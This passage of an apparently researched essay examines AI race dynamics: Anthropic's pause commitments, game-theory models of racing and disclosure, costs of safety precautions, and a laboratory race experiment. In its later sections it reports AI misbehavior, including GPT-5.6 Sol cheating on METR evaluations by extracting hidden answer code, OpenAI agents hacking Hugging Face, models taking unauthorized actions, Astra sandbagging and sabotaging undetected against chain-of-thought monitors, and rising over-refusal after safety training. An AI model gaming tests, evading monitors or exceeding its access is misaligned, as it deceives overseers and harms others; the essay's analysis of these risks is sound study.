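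Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the general commitment to pause. An appendix instead commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and the commitment to delay lasts only while it believes it has a "significant lead".
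- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their overall reduction in risk.

The second commitment doesn't require a lead. It applies when caution won't leave Anthropic behind less careful rivals, because the rivals are careful too.

Williams and Freund point out that "highly capable" sets a very high bar. The model would have to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. They also write that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and weaken them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

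Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the race models. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said in February that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The first commitment resembles the leader's choice in the 2013 model, except that the model's leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will then have to use its judgment. Because the commitment requires clear evidence of a lead, a company that was a year ahead but lacked that evidence would have no duty to wait.

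In April, Anthropic clarified that it may consider pausing even when neither commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies. The July 2026 version adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

The lead condition is good evidence of what Anthropic thinks it can promise, but weak evidence of how much slack leaders have. The commitment doesn't specify how long a significant lead is, and a company can make a conditional promise without expecting to meet the condition. It also doesn't show that a company without a lead would cut its existing precautions. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

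### How much time leaders have

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei called the delay significant given the fierce competition among the major American AI companies. He said the decision was not a response to a security incident. The company planned to use the time to work on security, alignment and monitoring, and said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

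If six weeks is significant, the gaps between the leading companies are probably weeks or months. This is a rough inference from the remarks of one chief executive, who has a reason to make his company's sacrifice look large. Leads that short would leave time for few of the precautions in the early arguments. Six weeks is about a quarter of Bostrom's six-month test, and about 6 percent of the two years that Yudkowsky thought care would add to a long project.

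The delay does show that a leading company can choose to wait without an agreement that binds its rivals. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and that in some cases circumstances leave it no choice.

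The difference between what Anthropic asks of everyone and what it does alone may be a better indication of its slack. According to Business Today, Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day restriction of its own. It may lengthen that period, and a first trial would probably be short anyway. But if 14 days is the longest it thinks it can wait while its rivals are free to continue, its lead allows about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it considers appropriate.

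## What secrecy and knowledge of rivals do to caution

A leader can use its lead for caution only if it knows it has one. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, depends on clear evidence about its competitors' models, which the company often lacks. More disclosure could provide that evidence, but Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2013 that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In later models, disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous.

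Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up three things a developer might learn: who is ahead, how careful its rivals are, and how dangerous the technology is. A company could publish its test scores without revealing its precautions, or warn others of a new danger without revealing how far along its own work is. The 2013 result concerns only who is ahead.

### What the 2013 result covers

In the 2013 model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But a real developer knows at least its own staff, computing power and results, so the practical choice is usually between keeping capabilities private and making them public. Neither is always safer in the model. For example, with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the earlier risk table shows a lower risk when capabilities are public.

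Public information about capabilities encourages caution when enmity between teams is low. A runner-up that knows it is behind and doesn't much mind losing gives up easily, so the leader can be careful. When capabilities are private, no team knows whether it is behind, and each cuts precautions in case doing so decides the race. At full enmity the runner-up never gives up, and the advantage of public information disappears.

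### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the 2013 model but drop the rule that the best performer always wins. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before, but luck also matters. The state with the better performance wins with probability

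1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance translates into victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, any lead wins for certain, which is the 2013 rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same curve, with technological uncertainty in place of decisiveness.

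Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high once researchers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more. When two states know they are equally capable, the paper's equations imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1 (full safety), where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. With e at 0.9, they take full precautions when m is below about 2.2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and to 0.11 when m is 20.

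### When rivals learn that they are close

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the 2013 model: no information, private information and public information. They find that states with no information are always at least as safe as states with private information. Public information can be more or less safe than private information, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply.

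The table shows both effects for two pairs of rivals with e at 0.9. It lists the risk of disaster implied by the two models' equations.

| Capabilities | Private information, any lead wins | Public information, any lead wins | Public information, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 37% | 89% | 55% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 37% | 0% | 10% |

With private information, the stronger state takes the same precautions in a close race as in an uneven one because it can't tell them apart. Disclosure makes the close race much more dangerous and removes the danger from the uneven one.

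The last column shows how luck changes these results. Close rivals become more careful, since a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees victory. The uneven race becomes a little more dangerous, because the weaker state takes few precautions and now wins 16 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as luck matters more in the race, states become more careful, and their caution rises much faster when information is public. Close rivals who know each other's capability end up almost level in performance, and a little luck reduces the value of a small cut in safety effort most when rivals are that close. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually further ahead, so the same amount of luck changes its prospects less.

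In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and private information is safer above that. As m increases without limit, however, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent in both cases. If differences in capability are larger than in this example, public information remains more dangerous even at that limit. States with no information face no risk until m reaches about 4.8, and their risk never exceeds 20 percent.

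These results favor revealing capabilities early, while success is uncertain, and keeping them private in the final stages. They also suggest that hype can do harm, because states that wrongly believe progress is rapid and certain will overestimate what they can gain by cutting precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations of information and distance with historical cases.

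| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| **Public capabilities** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race fits the theory only in part. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it knew it was ahead. The cases also show more clearly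 how hard states competed than what happened to precautions.

### Openness that narrows the lead

A developer that publishes test results reveals the size of its lead to rivals, but publishing code reduces that lead. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the frontier. In the 2013 model's terms, openness about code lowers μ, which increases the danger whatever the teams know about each other.

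A narrow lead rules out precautions like Bostrom's six-month test or his safe but much slower system. The larger the group near the frontier, the more likely it is to include a developer who will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom adds that a leader might need to accept a slower system only temporarily. With a large enough lead, it could use that time to find a more efficient safety method or negotiate a worldwide agreement to prevent anyone from launching unsafe systems.

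Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Outside researchers can work on the safety of a system only if they have access to it. That access also helps them make the system more capable, but he thinks safety may gain more. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test more objectively, and outsiders may correct that bias. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit, although opening up could have the reverse effect if the developer is unusually altruistic.

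Openness could also reduce the incentive to win. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. And openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolize the technology. Krakovna (2016) says in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear such a monopoly.

Sharing code early has smaller drawbacks, because the information would probably spread before the final stage anyway. A developer could therefore be open at first and become secretive later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer keeps this option, its early openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI, so it loses one of the main benefits of being open.

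He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good if it reveals little else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals, which can build trust. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race.

### Progress that stays hidden until release

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy about capabilities does a different kind of harm by giving a firm time to break away from a rival before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of racing and pacing by adding a delay, L, between developing a system internally and releasing it. A firm sees its own progress immediately but its rival's only after the delay. A system earns profits and creates danger only after its release.

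Suppose both firms are pacing, so that their released systems stay at the safety threshold, which advances at speed g. One firm then secretly starts racing at full speed. Its rival finds out after L units of time and starts racing too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both race. A firm therefore gains more from racing in secret when its rival takes longer to find out.

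Whether pacing can survive depends on where the hazard lies relative to the same two cutoffs as before:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing isn't an equilibrium at any delay.
- If it is at or above that cutoff, and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only when L is no longer than a critical value, L\*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay.

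The critical delay, L\*, is the delay at which a firm's expected payoff from racing in secret equals its payoff from pacing. The table gives L\* for the example used earlier, calculated with the paper's formulas and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

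At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. Secret racing is worth 0.382 with a delay of 0.3, so both firms keep pacing, but with a delay of 1 it is worth 0.410, and they no longer do.

A short delay makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. It is still an equilibrium for both firms to race at every delay, even when the hazard is high, because firms that start level and both race stay level. Neither firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, since the other still sets the frontier.

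Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release. A firm could do this by having an independent evaluator inside the company report on systems in development. The advice depends on firms being able to respond to what they learn. In the 2013 model, a team makes a single choice, so information about a rival can only help it decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about a rival's capability also shows whether the rival is keeping to the agreed pace.

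The assumption that unreleased systems pose no danger makes secrecy look less harmful than it may be. If an accident could happen inside a laboratory, a hidden race would be dangerous before anyone outside could notice it.

### Knowing how careful a rival is

Evidence that a rival is careful can make a developer more careful too. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both states choose their safety levels at the same time. With two equally capable states, m at 5 and e at 0.9, each chooses a safety level of 0.44, and the risk of disaster is 56 percent. If one state could instead commit to full safety first, and the other could check this, the same equations give 0.81 as the other's best response, and the risk falls to 14 percent.

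The committed state now wins only 28 percent of the time, yet its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.34 because whoever wins is much less likely to cause a disaster. Its rival gains even more, from 0.24 to 0.61. But the committed state could do better still by secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.68, so its rival has reason to believe the promise only if it can check the precautions themselves.

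Learning that a rival is careless has the opposite effect. In the same example, the best response to a rival that takes no precautions is a safety level of only 0.26. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a similar result when they assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

A rival's carelessness matters even more if the rival can cause a disaster without winning. When the loser accounts for half of the overall safety, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. States with no information and enmity of 0.9 then choose a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless they would otherwise have had more safety than they needed.

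In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped. In their model, two firms develop at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Beyond a certain level of technology, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

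When a rival is slow to learn that a firm has stopped, the firm gives up profits while the rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. The shorter the average detection delay, the less they overshoot.

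Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever can both be equilibria. Slightly faster detection can then make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting, so it no longer stops first. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

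These results apply to leaders who say they would stop if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." A report that a rival has stopped training would be more useful to a company in that position than another set of test scores.

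### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

All these models assume that developers know and agree on the danger. If they don't, evidence about the danger can change their behavior more than evidence about each other. In the pacing example, two firms that believe the hazard is 0.4 will race even if they can see each other's progress without delay. If new evidence convinces both that it is 0.9, pacing becomes possible if the delay is at most 0.61. If both believe it is 1.1, secrecy no longer prevents pacing.

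Evidence that the technology is safer than the firms thought would weaken restraint in the same way. But in Tan's model, neither kind of evidence would affect the decision, because the danger is the same whoever deploys first.

In the pacing model, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so a warning that reaches only the followers would do little unless they could convince the leader.

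## What precautions have cost in performance and time

The race models assume that caution slows development but don't measure by how much. Since 2022, researchers and AI companies have measured some of the effects of precautions. A precaution can lower an AI model's performance, use computing power, money or staff time, or delay a release. Because a race depends on timing, the other effects matter only when they cause delay, and often they don't. A rich company can buy more chips to run its safety checks, and a model that has lost a few points on a mathematics test can still launch on schedule.

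### Performance lost to safety training

Performance loss is the easiest effect of precautions to measure, because researchers can test the same model before and after safety training. OpenAI reported an early case in 2022, after training GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT. The new model followed instructions much better but did worse on several standard language tests. OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the feedback training.

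*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later, more systematic study of such losses by Lin and colleagues. They found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

Safety training has reduced performance far more in some reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version and a longer chain of reasoning in the other. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

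| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more harmful, so the safety training was partly reversing that effect. Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

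Both kinds of safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the direct delay was negligible. Any serious delay would come from recovering the lost accuracy.

Much of the loss in reasoning accuracy may come from safety examples that are badly matched to the model being trained. People or other models usually write the refusals, so the wording differs from what the model itself would produce. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, restate the examples in its own words before training it on them. Training on the original short refusals cut its reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the restated ones cut it only to 48.7 percent, with almost as many safe answers (96.3 percent instead of 99.5). Across three sets of safety examples, a loss of 9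 to 16 points remained after restating.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it had already learned which requests to refuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a good balance between safety and reasoning with a related method, in which the model generates its own safety examples.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the loss. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate s, the change to the model that would most improve its safety, and r, the change that would most improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they replace s with

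s − (s·r / |r|²) r

The product s·r is negative when the safety change s and the reasoning change r conflict, and the formula then removes the part of s that works against r. This fully protects reasoning only if each step is very small, but the remaining loss of reasoning ability has a known upper limit.

Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little. They rose from 45.9 to 47.4 percent for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent for one with 7 billion. The larger model's score on one coding test fell much more, from 39.8 to 33.7 percent.

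The safety training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests, which these tests don't measure. When Sun and colleagues gave it harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 5 percent before the training and 48 percent afterward, or 22 percent when the training included harmless examples. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refused 48 percent, so the nearly unchanged reasoning scores probably come from that version too.

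Safety training does not seem to reduce performance by a fixed amount, even when the data is the same. Training on a dataset called STAR-1 lowered average accuracy by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests and by 4 points in Sun and colleagues' tests, which used another model of similar size and mostly different benchmarks. These studies partly measure how well the training was done.

To convert a loss of accuracy into a delay, we would need to know how fast a company's models improve. If they gain 2 points a month on some test, a 7-point loss sets the company back three and a half months and a 1-point loss about two weeks. But a company can apply safety training only to the model it sells and keep using the original for research. Customers then get a slightly weaker product, but the next model isn't delayed. This works only if the original is safe enough to use inside the company.

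### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers may also get some safety from making models more capable, without separate safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' scores on safety tests with a single score for general capability and finds that around half of the safety tests correlate closely with capability. More capable models did better on tests of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks. Capability was much less closely related to bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the risk of helping someone build a weapon.

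These correlations don't establish the sign of k, the cost rate of safety, because they compare different models, whereas k depends on how a developer's speed changes when it does more safety work. They do show that many safety tests are poor measures of k, since a higher score may only reflect a more capable model. A real tradeoff is more likely to appear in tests of sycophancy and weapons risk, where greater capability tends to make the problem worse.

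### When cheating counts as failure

Bad behavior can also make a model less useful, so correcting that behavior may improve the product. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

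| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

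A customer who wants a working program gains nothing when a model fakes the test results. For that customer, the 11.3 hours are closer to the truth, and a developer would lose nothing of value by stopping the cheating. The developer might even gain if Sol cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks beyond its ability, it would score about 11 hours without cheating, and a company that advertised its test scores would look worse. METR's estimates don't show which case is true.

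OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one clear case where the same training improved both safety and performance. A model that could work on a problem for a long time sometimes took actions nobody had authorized. OpenAI noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and when it trained the model to remember them, the model also stayed aligned for longer. Customers would pay for better memory anyway, so k may be negative for this kind of training. But OpenAI also lost time, because it suspended internal access to the model while it built new tests and a monitoring system.

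GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is another possible example. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra answers dangerous requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety work.

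### Safety research by AI agents

Safety research may come to need much less staff time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

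For all ten problems, the best method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in longer conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for one of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly due to luck.

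An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. (The $960 leaves out the chips for training and the other AI systems that reviewed the agents' work.)

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviors. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A few days of automated work therefore came close to the result of a much larger effort, at least on behaviors the audit could detect.

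The agents reduced these problems without solving them. In two of the runs on sycophancy, for instance, they closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts. A model could also have lost abilities that their three capability tests don't cover.

All ten problems already had good tests, but much alignment research has none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when people can't easily judge the work, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident that it had aligned its model when it hadn't.

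Cheaper safety research also may not lower k. The same agents can work on capability, where feedback is easier to get, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly as a result. If an hour of capability work becomes more productive, a developer gives up more progress by spending that hour on safety.

### Monitoring and readable reasoning

Monitoring is the precaution with the clearest overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, although this varies widely between tasks.

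If a company had no spare chips and monitored everything it ran, a 20 percent overhead would turn a ten-month project into a twelve-month one. If monitored work took up half of its computing power, the project would take eleven months. A company that could buy enough extra chips would spend more money but still finish in ten months.

Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out anything that would be penalized. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that the automated graders used in training shouldn't have access to a model's reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. METR saw OpenAI's restraint here as a good sign, since Sol's misbehavior had remained easy to detect.

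The rule against grading a model's reasoning during training requires almost no computing power, but it takes away a training tool. A grader that could read the reasoning might penalize a plan to cheat even when the finished work looked fine. It is unknown how much performance developers give up by doing without such graders. The rule also takes some care to follow. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training some recent models, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with the company's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

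Reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to misbehavior anyway. Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehavior from the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But if monitors catch less with the same computing power, each unit of safety takes more computing power, and k rises.

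A developer might also have to turn down a more efficient design to keep its models' reasoning readable. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use. If they did so to protect monitoring, they gave up efficiency for safety, as the tradeoff premise describes, and it would be useful to know how much.

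### Staff time and delay

There is little public information about how much staff time precautions take at the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its safety work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. That is two person-years of Apollo's time. OpenAI's research loses the time that its own staff spend answering questions and preparing data, which could be a small fraction of the two person-years, or a large one if the evaluators need the few people who understand a training run.

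OpenAI has said that precautions delayed its work. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems from the internet. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

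These statements are the best evidence for the tradeoff premise, because they come from a leading developer and directly concern time. They don't include how many days each requirement added. Moving research to secure systems is also largely a one-time job, while a safety review delays every new model. Some of the delay resulted from earlier carelessness. If OpenAI had isolated its research systems before July, it would still have had to do the engineering but might have avoided the emergency shutdown.

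### What would settle the size and sign of k

Training a model to refuse harmful requests now seems to have little effect on performance or development time if the developer does it well, and so does correcting bad behavior that a good test can detect. Isolating research systems and waiting for safety reviews seem to delay development substantially. Monitoring could have a small or large effect, depending on how easily a company can get more chips. Nobody has measured how much performance or time developers lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable, or by guarding against failures for which no test exists.

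A developer could measure k for a single precaution by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, with the same staff and computing power, and taking the precaution with only one of them. Suppose the copy without the precaution reaches a given level of capability in 100 days and fails 4 percent of its safety tests, while the copy with it takes 105 days and fails 2 percent. The precaution then adds two and a half days for each percentage point of failures it prevents. If the copy with the precaution finished sooner, k would be negative. The developer would have to repeat the experiment at several levels of caution, because k probably isn't constant. It would also have to compare the delay with its lead, since five days matter only in a close race.

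For precautions that affect a whole company, keeping a log would be more practical than running an experiment. The company could record when each model was due, when it was ready, and which safety requirement caused any delay. Researchers would also need to track whether precautions still work as models improve. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces tests for one precaution, monitoring a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI has published some of the test data so that other developers can report comparable scores.

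The safety part of k is harder to measure than the time part. In the race models, a unit of safety is a reduction in the chance of disaster, while the experiment counts test failures. Halving those failures might halve the danger or barely affect it, and no developer has enough data on disasters to know which.

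## Whether developers under competition cut precautions

Measurements of delay can't show whether developers take fewer precautions in response to rivals. One way to study this is to build the delay into a game and watch how people play it.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people recruited online to play a version of the race that Han and colleagues modeled in 2019. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

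Unsafe also earned slightly more in each round, but a winner who had played it, unlike a loser, might lose everything. The chance of that was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The experiment's rules make Safe slower, so it tests how people respond to a tradeoff between safety and speed, not whether caution slows real developers.

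Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The table gives their choices after the first round.

| Risk cap | Participants analyzed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play Safe more often when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and those who chose riskier gambles in an earlier task did not play Unsafe more often. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it did take more risks. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the others, so the groups differed in more than the cap. (Nationality did not significantly predict people's choices.)

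The prize may explain why the cap mattered so little. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 50 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and gets all 100. The next table, calculated from the rules of the game, shows a player's expected total in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
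|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

Even at the highest cap, a single Unsafe round adds only a 10 percent risk and doubles the prize. The players also start level, like teams in the 2013 model when μ is close to 0, and those teams abandon almost every precaution. The human players still chose Safe 44 percent of the time at the two higher caps. But they were hardly cautious, since a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate under the 90 percent cap had a 51 percent chance of losing everything.

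After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match their rivals. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time. In a second analysis, which let each pair have its own tendency toward Unsafe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players may therefore settle into a shared level of risk early on, rather than copy each other move by move.

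The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step it was behind. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). The paper's estimates also imply that the effect reverses after other kinds of rounds.

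| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −16% |
| Both played Unsafe | −19% |

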